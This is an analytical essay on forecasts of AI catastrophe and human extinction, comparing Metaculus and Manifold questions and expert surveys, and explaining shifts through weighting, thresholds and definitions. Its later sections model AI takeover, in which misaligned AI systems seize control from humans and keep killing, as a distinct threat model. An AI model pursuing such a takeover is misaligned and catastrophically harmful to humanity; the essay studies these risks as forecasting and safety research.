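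The first drop, from 60 percent in October to 55.5 percent in December, shows the difference this makes. Only four people joined between those readings. If the mean counted everyone equally, four newcomers all answering zero would have lowered it only to 59 percent, so some earlier forecasters must have lowered or withdrawn their answers. But if the mean also favours recent forecasts, the four newest out of 230 had 13 percent of the weight. They could have caused the whole drop by answering 26 percent on average, with nobody else changing anything.

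By March 2025 another 11 people had joined. The 15 people who had joined since October would together have had 41 percent of the weight, enough to pull the median well below 45 percent if they had agreed with one another.

The estimate for AI as the cause changed in the same way. Early in 2025 Tamay's page showed 36.9 percent from 380 forecasters, and when the count reached 384 it showed 30 percent. Four more people could hardly have moved the median if every forecaster had counted equally, but the formula would have given them about a tenth of the weight.

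Such steep weights also make each reading noisy. By the usual formula for unequal weights, the current forecasts on the 95 percent question were worth only about 60 equally weighted ones in 2025. In a random sample of 60, the median falls between the 37th and 63rd percentiles of the wider population about 19 times in 20. With answers spread as they were in March 2025, that range runs from roughly 28 to 66 percent. (This assumes that answers are spread evenly between the quartiles and the median.)

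The readings of 57, 50, 45 and 30 percent could therefore all have come from a population whose opinion never changed, depending on who answered last. The 68 percent peak is just outside the range, and the 22 percent low is further outside it. Chance could explain much of the variation, but the full swing between 68 and 22 percent would require both an unusually high sample and an unusually low one.

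### Changes to the site

The launch of Metaculus's rebuilt website did not cause an immediate drop in the forecast, although the new software is an obvious possible cause because it arrived in the same period. *A Massive Rewrite, A Slate of Improvements, and Going Open Source* (Sylvain, 2024) announced the new version on 7 October 2024. The 95 percent forecast was 65 percent on Tamay's page that September, and the copy showing 68 percent includes headlines from up to three days after the announcement.

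A later change in the way Metaculus combines forecasts should have affected other questions too. The escalation forecast for "other risks" rose from 22 percent in October 2024 to 23.9 percent a year later, while AI's fell from 68 to 30 percent. This comparison is imperfect, because a change in weighting would have little effect on a question that attracts almost no new forecasts. But the forecast for a catastrophe from any cause, which had plenty of forecasters, also rose, from 30 percent on Tamay's page in autumn 2024 to 35 percent a year later. A technical fault could explain AI's fall only if it lowered the AI forecasts without lowering the others.

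AI forecasting programs are also an unlikely cause. Metaculus began running contests for them in 2024, but it leaves their answers out of its aggregates by default.

The option to withdraw a forecast is harder to rule out as a cause of the fall. Metaculus (2025) listed it among the improvements of the previous months. A withdrawn forecast no longer counts towards the Community Prediction, so the median can move without anybody changing their mind. In an example on the site's help page, three people forecast 80, 60 and 20 percent, and the Community Prediction falls from 60 to 50 percent when the person who forecast 60 withdraws. If several people had recently given high forecasts for AI and then withdrawn them, the median would have dropped. The forecaster counts don't show whether this happened.

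Metaculus also withdraws forecasts automatically, by default once a tenth of a question's lifetime has passed since the user last updated or reaffirmed them. The 95 percent question runs from January 2019 to the end of 2099, so a tenth of its lifetime is about eight years, and even a forecast from its first day would not lapse by default before February 2027. Automatic withdrawal therefore can't explain the fall, unless users had chosen a much shorter limit. When the oldest forecasts lapse, the effect should be slight because they already have so little weight.

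### New people or changed minds

Metaculus attracted very different users in early 2025. More than 17,000 people registered for a forecasting contest with the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, ten times as many as the year before, and over 3,000 joined a series with the blogger Scott Alexander. Thousands of Brazilians joined the site at about the same time.

Few of the newcomers went straight to the Ragnarök questions, and the 95 percent forecast had already fallen to 57 percent before they arrived. But the question then gained 63 forecasters between March and late October 2025, nearly as many as in the three and a half years before the peak. Tamay had warned that people who worry about global catastrophes are more likely to answer questions about them. If the newcomers came for prizes or out of general curiosity, they were probably less familiar with the argument that a hostile AI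 would kill everyone, and less likely to believe it.

This explanation would fit all three links. People without a special interest in AI might still expect a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic, so they would lower the two AI forecasts without lowering the forecast for a catastrophe from any cause. It is still a guess because nobody has published the newcomers' answers separately.

To earn points, newcomers might also have submitted forecasts that differed slightly from what they believed. That would have lowered the escalation chance most, and it did fall furthest. But Metaculus won't award the points until 2101, and the contests' cash prizes were unrelated to the Ragnarök series.

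Some forecasters may have changed their minds, perhaps because they began to count wars fought with AI weapons, or attacks that people carry out with an AI's help, as AI catastrophes. That would lower the escalation chance, but it should also have raised AI's share of the blame. Instead the share fell from 37 percent in October 2024 to 28 percent in August 2025 and 25 percent by June 2026, the last two figures both from Tamay's page. The spread of answers also narrowed, as the upper quartile fell from 75 percent at the start of 2025 to 54 percent that August while the lower quartile hardly moved. The recent forecasts evidently included fewer from people who were nearly certain that AI would be to blame.

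Doubt that powerful AI will ever exist is also a poor explanation for the low figures of 2026. That June, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was February 2033, with a 75% chance that it would arrive by June 2041. Most of these 1,900 forecasters had not answered the Ragnarök questions, but the people who did answer them would have to disagree enormously with this group to expect no such system before 2100.

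The Community Prediction can move because forecasters change their minds or because different people are forecasting, and it doesn't show which. To separate the two, someone would have to compare the October 2024 and August 2025 answers of people who had forecasts in place on both dates.

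## 2023 to 2026: forecasts of AI disasters from a hundred deaths upward

The Ragnarök questions cover only disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity, so they leave out an AI disaster that kills a hundred people, or even a hundred million. Forecasters have estimated the probability of smaller disasters in other Metaculus questions, on Manifold and in surveys of experts. Some of these forecasts have deadlines only a few years away, so they can be checked much sooner than forecasts for 2100.

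Two Metaculus questions cover events "precipitated by AI malfunction" before 2032. The lower threshold is 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and the higher is 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, both in 2021 dollars. Any event that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower, so dividing the higher threshold's forecast by the lower's gives the chance of a disaster meeting the higher threshold, given that one meets the lower.

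| Community Prediction | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | Escalation chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 75% | 25% | 33% |
| Early 2025 | 80% | 25% | 31% |
| October 2025 | 80% | 40% | 50% |

The top row combines a January copy of Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which had 135 forecasters, with a December copy of the Metaculus question on the higher tier, which had only 36. The October figures come from a list of related questions under dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, a question about AI cyberattacks. By then the higher tier had 41 forecasters. The rise of 15 percentage points came with only five more forecasters, so the new escalation chance is no more reliable than the old one.

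The 80 percent forecast is surprisingly high given the question's rules. The AI must behave unexpectedly, and a disaster doesn't count if a human ordered it or if it resulted from human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system. Most industrial accidents involve some negligence. Many forecasters probably responded to the question's title and paid little attention to the exclusions.

Manifold has a similar market with different exclusions, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*. It counts each death as $10 million, so 50 deaths plus $500 million of damage would be enough. It excludes incidents caused by narrow machine-learning models. In October 2025 traders gave such an incident a 71 percent chance by the end of 2030, the same as in July. Over those months they lowered the chance by the end of 2026 from 34 percent to 25 percent.

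### Ladders of death tolls

The Manifold user scrooge mcduck created sets of markets that count only deaths, to find out how traders expect the likelihood of an AI disaster to vary with its death toll. Plagues and wars roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an event rarer by a similar factor. Some people expect AI to be almost all or nothing, with a few deaths from self-driving cars and then, a few years later, everybody dead at once. The user doubts that they have enough evidence to predict something so far from the usual pattern.

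The ladder for disasters before 2029 is the one that broke the nesting rule. The ladder for 2040 was in the right order in April 2025, according to Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*

| Deaths from one AI disaster before 2040 | Probability | Chance of getting here from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | |
| 1,000 | 60% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 60% |
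| 100,000 | 29% | 81% |
| 1 million | 25% | 86% |
| 10 million | 18% | 72% |
| 100 million | 16% | 89% |
| 1 billion | 7% | 44% |

Up to 100 million deaths, the probability falls by about 23 percent on average with each tenfold increase in the death toll. It falls by more than half between 10,000 and 100 million deaths, whereas the prices from 10,000 deaths upward would have been nearly equal if traders had expected AI to kill either fewer than 10,000 people or nearly everyone. The individual steps deserve little attention because each death toll has a separate market, and the one for 10 million deaths had nine traders.

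The two sets of forecasts also contradict each other. Early in 2025 traders put the chance of 10,000 deaths before 2029 at 56 percent, and in April they put the chance before 2040 at only 36 percent. Any disaster before 2029 is also a disaster before 2040, so the later deadline can't have the lower probability unless opinion changed sharply in a few weeks or months.

A single market divided into ranges avoids the nesting problem, because its probabilities have to add up to about 100 percent. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* uses such ranges for harm done within a three-day period by 2027, but it had only three traders. Its upper ranges add up to 15 percent for at least 1,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and 5 percent for at least 100,000 deaths or $100 billion. Metaculus' *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously* proposed thresholds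 from 100 to a million deaths caused by a rogue AI before 2050, but in December 2024 it was still awaiting approval and had no forecasts.

### The same death toll under different rules

The probability of a million deaths before 2040 is 25 percent in scrooge mcduck's ladder. It stood at 10 percent in April 2025 on Manifold's *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths*, which had three traders. A version split by date, Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, implied 15 percent in February 2026 and had eight traders.

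For a disaster to count on the ladder, the AI must have done something malicious, reckless or foolish, and the deaths must come from one source. Deaths caused by an AI correctly following an authorised person's orders don't count. The rogue-AI market split by date has a stricter rule on blame, which excludes any disaster whose risk the operators knew about and ignored. Read literally, this rule could exclude an AI takeover at a company whose own staff had warned of one. The market's rule on death tolls is looser than the ladder's, since it combines incidents within 365 days.

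Another Manifold market, on a million deaths or $100 billion of damage from AI before 2030, stood at 32 percent in early 2025. It includes misuse and war as well as an AI's own decisions. Traders rated a smaller toll, 100,000 deaths before 2029, less likely, most likely because the million-death market has looser rules. In a market on 1,000 deaths by 2035, Manifold users discussed whether a fleet of self-driving cars would count if it were safer than human drivers but its rare crashes eventually killed 1,000 people, and the answer was yes. Because the markets' rules differ, their probabilities can't be compared by death toll alone.

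Pandemics are the hardest disasters to classify. A trader asked scrooge mcduck whether a pandemic with more than 10 million deaths would count if a laboratory had used AI to design a bioweapon and started the pandemic by accident. scrooge mcduck hadn't decided. It would depend on how obvious the human blunders were, how safe the laboratory had been before, and how much the AI had contributed to the virus's deadliness. Since scrooge mcduck also considers synthetic plagues a massive risk, a large part of the probability at the higher death tolls depends on a ruling that nobody can predict.

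### Bets that cannot pay

A market can't reward people for correctly betting on extinction. A YES share on Manifold pays one mana, the site's play money, if the event happens. Someone who thinks AI has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone would normally value that share at 0.20 mana, but they could never spend the winnings because they would be dead. A NO share pays in every future where they survive.

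Traders who cared only about profit would therefore push the price towards zero, but few have a reason to trade. In June 2026 the market on AI wiping out humanity before 2100 stood at 14 percent, with 814 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. A NO share bought for 0.86 mana would return 16 percent by 2100, or about 0.2 percent a year. Because neither side offers a worthwhile profit, the price mostly reflects the opinions of people who trade to express them. A commenter under Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* called such markets "mana-weighted polls".

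They aren't very coherent polls either. In early 2025 the prices for extinction through AI before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all 12 or 13 percent, implying little additional risk after 2060. Traders on Manifold also rated extinction from any cause before 2030 as less likely than extinction through AI before 2030. The creator of the market on all causes blamed the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it.

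Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who considers extinction through AI very likely, tried to solve the payout problem with a market that ends early. The market is on extinction before 2030, but he planned to cancel it in 2027 and return everyone's stakes. Until then, someone who buys YES at 13 percent can profit by selling at 20 percent, without waiting for the outcome. In early 2025 the price was 13 percent, compared with 5 percent on an ordinary market with the same deadline.

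This removes the penalty for betting YES, but no event settles the price. A trader should buy at 13 percent only if they expect other traders to become more worried before 2027, for example because of a scare. This holds whether the trader puts the chance of extinction at 30 percent or thinks 13 percent is far too high. Yudkowsky's market may also attract people who agree with him, which could explain the gap between 13 and 5 percent even if the payout rule had no effect.

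Traders' inability to collect after a catastrophe can also distort markets on lower death tolls. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5 percent, with seven traders. Yudkowsky commented there that AI would kill everyone in most such cases, so the market priced only cases in which half a billion people die and Manifold still pays out. Suppose that 10 of 100 possible futures contain a billion deaths from AI and that nobody can collect in six of those. A trader seeking profit considers only the other 94 futures, and because YES pays in four of them, offers about 4 percent instead of 10. This may explain some of the steep drop between 100 million and a billion deaths on the 2040 ladder.

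### Questions to experts and forecasting teams

Many surveys cover only one level of severity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the wording from Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", for which the median was 5 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports forecasts from 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried side put existential catastrophe at 20 percent and the sceptics at 0.12 percent, but the main question didn't cover less severe disasters either.

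The forecasting team Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance of AI causing deaths on the scale of a million within ten years. Members answered 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40 percent, and the published aggregate was 9.7 percent. That matches the geometric mean of their odds, while the ordinary average is 17 percent. One member wavered between 0.2 and 20 percent. Another put the chance of superintelligence arriving within the decade at about 40 percent, and the chance of a million deaths if it did at about 70 percent, which implies a 28 percent chance from superintelligence alone.

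In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise. For each AI risk they knew about, the experts divided their probabilities among five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm, such as the global collapse of democracy. Without new safeguards, the average probability of catastrophic harm by late 2030 was 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities and at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical, affordable safeguards, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12 percent.

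The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel, LEAP, whose second survey, in autumn 2025, included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. In the ninth survey, in May and June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of AI harm at two levels of severity. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines the lower level as an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median probability given for such an event was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public.

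The upper tier was an AI catastrophe, with the usual threshold of 10 percent of people dying within five years. The institute published the experts' medians for a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| AI catastrophe, experts' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
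| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Superforecasters gave the smaller disaster a higher probability than the experts did, although in 2022 superforecasters had been far less worried about catastrophe than AI experts were. They apparently find it plausible that AI will kill dozens of people and become sceptical only at higher death tolls.

### Money in place of deaths

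In most of these questions, a disaster can qualify through financial damage instead of deaths. Dividing the damage threshold by the death threshold gives the loss equivalent to one death, which differs greatly between questions.

| Question | Deaths | Or damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Manifold, before 2030 | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
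| Metaculus, lower tier | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Metaculus, higher tier | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| LEAP, lower tier | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

A threshold of $100 billion is low for a question about a million deaths. Technology companies lost roughly $1 trillion in market value when the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI model went viral in early 2025, and the Manifold market's rules don't explicitly exclude such losses.

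Saeri and colleagues note that the 2022 tournament's forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2030 were far lower, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, but that its threshold was 800 million deaths instead of one million. Their own definition of catastrophe could be met by financial or intangible harm as well as by deaths, which probably explains at least as much of the gap. Their experts gave false information a 12.8 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, and few of them can have had in mind that it would kill a million people within five years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

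LEAP's figures give a rough idea of how much the $1 billion threshold raises the Metaculus forecast. The experts gave the smaller disaster a 62 percent chance of happening by 2050 and, if it did, a one in four chance of happening by 2031, which implies about a 16 percent chance by 2031 (0.25 × 62). Metaculus users gave 80 percent to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, counting only malfunctions. If both groups agreed about deaths, at least 64 of those 80 points would have to come from accidents that cost more than $1 billion but kill fewer than 100 people, as a failed software update at a large company could.

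### Before and after the 10 percent line

Nearly all of the drop in probability comes before the death toll reaches 10 percent of humanity. LEAP's experts give 62 percent for the small disaster and 5 percent for a catastrophe by 2050 with rapid progress, a drop of 57 points. They gave no figure for extinction, but in the 2022 tournament the AI experts' medians for 2050, in Hadshar's tables, were 5 percent for catastrophe and 1.1 percent for extinction, a drop of about four points. Prices on the 2040 ladder fall by 71 points between 100 deaths and a billion, and can fall by at most seven more at higher tolls.

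Measured in percentage points, the drop in probability between the death of a tenth of humanity and the death of all of it looks less important than it is. From 50 deaths to a tenth of humanity, the toll grows tenfold about seven times and the experts' probability falls from 62 percent to 5, an average fall of about 30 percent for each tenfold step. In the single tenfold step from a tenth of humanity to all of it, the probability falls by 78 percent. The comparison is rough because it joins two groups of experts, and because the 62 percent covers every scenario and includes the $100 billion route, while the 5 percent assumes rapid progress. With slow progress, the drop between 50 deaths and a tenth of humanity would be larger, from 62 percent to 1.

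Some LEAP forecasters thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The 22 people who had answered Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) were less hopeful. In December 2024 they gave a 69 percent chance that the policy response to such a disaster would be insufficient. In April 2026 five traders on Manifold gave an 87 percent chance that AI would kill 100 people more than a year before it killed a billion, which would at least give governments time to respond. But that market settles only if a billion people die, and a commenter there pointed out that few people expect Manifold to exist by then.

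## What the forecasts imply about an AI catastrophe ending in extinction

The main forecasts made between 2008 and 2026 imply that an AI catastrophe has an 18 to 100 percent chance of ending in extinction or close to it. The table lists them alongside the same groups' figures for nuclear war and pandemics. A dash means no figure is available.

| Group and date | Lower tier | Upper tier | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemic |
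|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference guests, 2008 | A billion dead | Extinction | 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | About two billion dead | Extinction or permanent collapse | 100% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Metaculus Prediction, February 2021 | 10% dead | 95% loss | 47% | 7% | 4% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 10% dead | Fewer than 5,000 left | 18% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 10% dead | Fewer than 5,000 left | 25% | – | – |
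| Metaculus Prediction, September 2023 | 10% dead | 95% loss | 55% | 2% | 5% |
| Community Prediction, autumn 2024 | 10% dead | 95% loss | 68% | – | 8% |
| Community Prediction, June 2026 | 10% dead | 95% loss | 30% | – | – |

The pandemic column leaves out natural pandemics wherever a group forecast them separately. The 2023 figures come from dividing the two columns in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*. The 8 percent figure is from Metaculus and covers any biological catastrophe.

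### Definitions and opinions

The tournament's figures are lower than those of Metaculus partly because its upper tier, a population below 5,000, is much harder to reach than a 95 percent loss. An AI catastrophe that gets that far has passed the Metaculus tier on the way:

P(under 5,000 left | AI catastrophe) = P(95% loss | AI catastrophe) × P(under 5,000 left | 95% loss through AI)

If the superforecasters had agreed with the 47 percent that Metaculus gave in 2021 for a 95 percent loss, they would have arrived at 18 percent by believing that 38 percent of AI near-extinctions go on to leave fewer than 5,000 people (0.18 / 0.47). For the AI experts' 25 percent, the figure is 53 percent. Both beliefs are plausible, so the difference in definitions alone could account for the whole gap. The tournament didn't ask its participants about a 95 percent loss, so there is no way to check this.

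Metaculus users have answered a question with the tournament's threshold, though. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) had a Community Prediction of 2 percent in October 2025, from 76 forecasters. The Ragnarök forecasts that month were 35 percent for a catastrophe and 27 percent for AI as the cause if one occurred, which implies a 9.5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe. Dividing 2 by 9.5 gives a 21 percent chance that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population to below 5000, between the superforecasters' 18 percent and the AI experts' 25 percent.

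That agreement is rough because Metaculus rounds to whole percentages, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 16 to 26 percent. The two questions also use different standards for AI's causal role. According to *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, lbiii's question counts events that would have been extremely unlikely "but for" the substantial involvement of AI in the year before. The Ragnarök rule is stricter because it requires a catastrophe to result principally from AI, so 21 percent is probably a little too high.

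Other differences in the table have to be differences of opinion. The superforecasters and the AI experts answered identical questions in 2022. The 68 and 30 percent on Metaculus also come from identical questions, though perhaps from different people. Definitions are unlikely to explain the Oxford guests' 100 percent, because extinction is slightly harder to reach than a population below 5,000, and starting from a billion deaths instead of 820 million should barely matter. Rounding and blank answers may still explain part of it.

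### Two kinds of AI catastrophe

Wherever the table allows a comparison, the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction is at least five times as high for AI as for nuclear war or a pandemic. People who disagree on almost everything else about AI agree on this ranking.

A simple model can explain it. Some AI catastrophes are takeovers, in which AI systems seize control from humans and can go on killing after resistance has stopped. The rest are limited disasters, such as accidents, misuse by terrorists, or wars fought with AI weapons. Limited disasters kill people in much the same ways as nuclear wars and pandemics do, and should stop short of near-extinction about as often. The overall escalation chance is then a weighted average:

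c = w·t + (1 − w)·m

Here *c* is the escalation chance, *w* is the share of AI catastrophes that are takeovers, *t* is the chance that a takeover that kills a tenth of humanity goes on to kill 95 percent, and *m* is the same chance for a limited disaster. None of the exercises had separate questions about takeovers and limited disasters, so we have to assume values, here 0.9 for *t* and 0.03 for *m*. The value for *m* is in line with forecasts for other risks, which run from 1 percent for a climate disaster (on Tamay's question in 2024) to 8 percent for a biological one.

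Rearranging the formula gives the share of takeovers that each forecast implies:

w = (c − m) / (t − m)

The October 2024 figure of 68 percent gives a *w* of 0.65 / 0.87, or about 75 percent. The June 2026 figure of 30 percent gives 0.27 / 0.87, or about 31 percent.

Nuclear wars and pandemics have no equivalent of a takeover, so for them *w* is zero and *c* is 3 percent. If only one AI catastrophe in ten were a takeover, *c* would be 12 percent. A forecaster can therefore think that most AI catastrophes will be limited disasters and still rate an AI catastrophe as several times more likely than a nuclear war to end in extinction.

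The escalation chance can also fall without near-extinction becoming less likely. Suppose that out of 1,000 possible futures, 75 contain a takeover and 25 contain a limited disaster. About 68 of those 100 futures end in near-extinction, so the escalation chance, *c*, is 68 percent. If forecasters then come to expect 170 limited disasters and still 75 takeovers, the escalation chance drops to 30 percent, but near-extinction becomes slightly more likely, because five of the 170 limited disasters lead to it.

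Applied to the Ragnarök forecasts, the model gives these probabilities for each kind of catastrophe by 2100:

| Community Prediction | AI catastrophe | Escalation chance | Takeover | Limited disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 5.3% | 51% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| October 2024 | 11.1% | 68% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| June 2026 | 8.8% | 30% | 2.7% | 6.0% |

The escalation chance is lower in 2026 than in 2021 almost entirely because the chance of a limited disaster grew two and a half times, while the chance of a takeover hardly moved. The drop since October 2024 is different because the implied chance of a takeover also fell, by two thirds.

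These results depend on the assumed values, and the next table varies them.

| t | m | Takeover share if c is 68% | Takeover share if c is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 75% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 0.03 | 67% | 28% |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 97% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | impossible | 57% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 73% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 69% | 14% |

The answer depends mostly on how deadly takeovers are when the escalation chance is high, but the assumption about limited disasters matters much more when that chance is low. A forecaster at the October 2024 median had to think that at least 68 percent of takeovers that kill a tenth of humanity go on to kill nearly everyone, because a weighted average cannot exceed its larger component.

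The fall from 68 to 30 percent could have come from a change in *t* alone, with *w* staying at 75 percent and *t* dropping from 0.9 to 0.39. Metaculus users may have come to think that an AI in control would leave more people alive, without expecting a smaller share of takeovers.

Researchers disagree about how likely an AI takeover is to end in human extinction. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, expects a takeover by misaligned AIs to kill a large fraction of people but thinks literal extinction is unlikely. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and he doubts that anyone's plans should change much even if the estimated chance of extinction after a takeover moved from 10 to 90 percent. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He argues that humans would fight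 back, so an AI could let them die off as a by-product of industrial growth only if they had lost all power almost at once.

Levin's view is consistent with a high *t*, even if most takeovers are mild. Suppose that of 100 takeovers, 60 kill less than a tenth of humanity, five kill between 10 and 95 percent, and 35 kill nearly everyone. The 60 mild ones don't count as catastrophes, so *t* is 35 out of 40, or 88 percent. If takeovers usually killed a quarter or a half of humanity, *t* would be far lower.

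### From 95 percent dead to extinction

A near-extinction that only just qualifies would still leave more than 400 million people. Metaculus users have forecast the step from near-extinction to extinction in *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below* (2021), which sets the threshold at 400 million and counts any cause. In early October 2025 the forecast was 29 percent, with half the answers between 8 and 50 percent. Later that month it was 22 percent, with 44 forecasters both times. A commenter under Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* had quoted an earlier forecast of 40 percent.

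Luisa Rodriguez makes the main published case against such high figures in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* She considers whether the survivors of a collapse would die out within about a generation. She thinks this would be exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died but buildings and the climate were unharmed, very unlikely if 90 percent died in something like a nuclear winter, and fairly unlikely even if 99.99 percent died, which would leave 800,000 people. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

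Rodriguez estimates that leftover food and supplies would keep people alive for between a year and a decade, which would give them time to learn to farm and fish. Many already know how, since between one and two billion people are probably subsistence farmers. Farmers on familiar land also know how to live there. The European explorers Rodriguez discusses, such as the men of the Franklin expedition in the Arctic, starved for lack of that knowledge in places where local people lived well.

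Rodriguez's most important argument is that survivors would live in many scattered groups, all of which would have to die out for humanity to go extinct. If 8 million survivors lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it rises to 45 percent, and with eight groups of a million to 92 percent. Rodriguez doesn't find it plausible that groups of that size would be so likely to die out.

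A 95 percent loss leaves about fifty times as many survivors as her example. If the survivors lived in 410 groups of a million, each with an independent 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 0.99⁴¹⁰, or 1.6 percent. Anyone who answers 22 or 29 percent must be thinking of something that strikes all the groups together.

Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculation assumes the groups' fates are independent and will be too optimistic if they aren't. She also sets aside the possibility of a second catastrophe. Those are fair assumptions for a pandemic or a nuclear winter, which eventually subsides, but after a takeover the AI would still be there. If *t* is 0.9 and *m* is 0.03, takeovers cause 93 percent of AI near-extinctions even at the June 2026 reading, when they make up less than a third of AI catastrophes. Her argument is a good reason to think people would survive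 a limited disaster, but it has little bearing on most of the AI cases that reach this step.

A population that survives for 20 years after a collapse may still not recover. Metaculus' *Will human population size recover to 5 billion by 3000CE* applies only if the population falls below 400 million by 2100 and doesn't go extinct within 20 years. The forecast was 69 percent in March 2024, 66 percent that December, 75 percent in October 2025 and 61 percent in June 2026. There were only 31 forecasters at the last reading, so these changes probably mean little. Together, the October 2025 figures imply that a population that falls below 400 million has a 22 percent chance of dying out within 20 years and a 58.5 percent chance of reaching 5 billion by the year 3000 (0.78 × 0.75). The remaining 19.5 percent covers later extinction or survival with fewer than 5 billion people.

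Recovery would be slow according to Metaculus' *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million* (2020), which had a median forecast of 1,300 years to get back above a billion. If the decline stopped at 100 million, the population would be growing by about 0.18 percent a year. Getting from 400 million in 2100 to 5 billion by 3000 would take growth of 0.28 percent a year, so forecasters who think that recovery is likely must expect a less severe collapse to leave people much better placed to rebuild.

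*Population after a catastrophe* argues, more pessimistically, that a pre-industrial society might never industrialise again with an altered climate and depleted fossil fuels, and that "eventual extinction seems to be a likely outcome". A commenter replied that losing 90 percent of the population would not necessarily make the whole world pre-industrial, and that after some AI catastrophes there might be more industry than before. The remaining industry would help the survivors only if they controlled it.

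### Whether the Metaculus forecasts contradict each other

Metaculus also has a much older question on extinction from any cause, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017). In October 2025 the forecast was 1 percent, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The table compares it with the other forecasts from that autumn.

| Outcome | Probability | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% loss, any cause | 35% | asked directly |
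| 10% loss through AI | 9.5% | 35% × 27% |
| 95% loss, any cause | 3.5% | 35% × 10% |
| 95% loss through AI | 2.8% | 9.5% × 30% |
| Fewer than 5,000 left through AI | 2% | asked directly |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | asked directly |
| Extinction within 20 years of a 95% loss | 0.8% | 3.5% × 22% |

*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post, argues that Metaculus's forecasts contradict each other. When it was published, Metaculus put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.3 percent, while the Ragnarök questions implied that a 95 percent population loss was at least 12 times as likely. One reader replied that these are different questions. By then the forecasts were 0.5 percent for extinction and 3.5 percent for a 95 percent loss. These are consistent if 14 percent of catastrophes that large end in extinction, which is a reasonable view.

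The reply is correct but incomplete, because Metaculus also has a question about that last step. The forecasts there were far above 14 percent. The commenter reported 40 percent, and the figure was 30 percent in December 2024. Any two of the three forecasts could be right, but not all three. The same commenter on Manifold had multiplied a chain of Metaculus forecasts to get a 3.6 percent chance of extinction through AI this decade, and pointed out that the Metaculus forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was only 1.4 percent.

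By autumn 2025 that conflict had mostly disappeared. The product of the three any-cause forecasts is 0.8 percent, close to the 1 percent on jzima's question. The outlier is now lbiii's question, where forecasters give a 2 percent chance that AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. That is twice the chance jzima's forecasters give to extinction from any cause. Both forecasts could be right if an AI deliberately kept a few thousand people alive in half of those futures. It's much more likely that the 76 people who answered lbiii's question are more worried than the 1,800 who answered jzima's, or that rounding exaggerates the gap.

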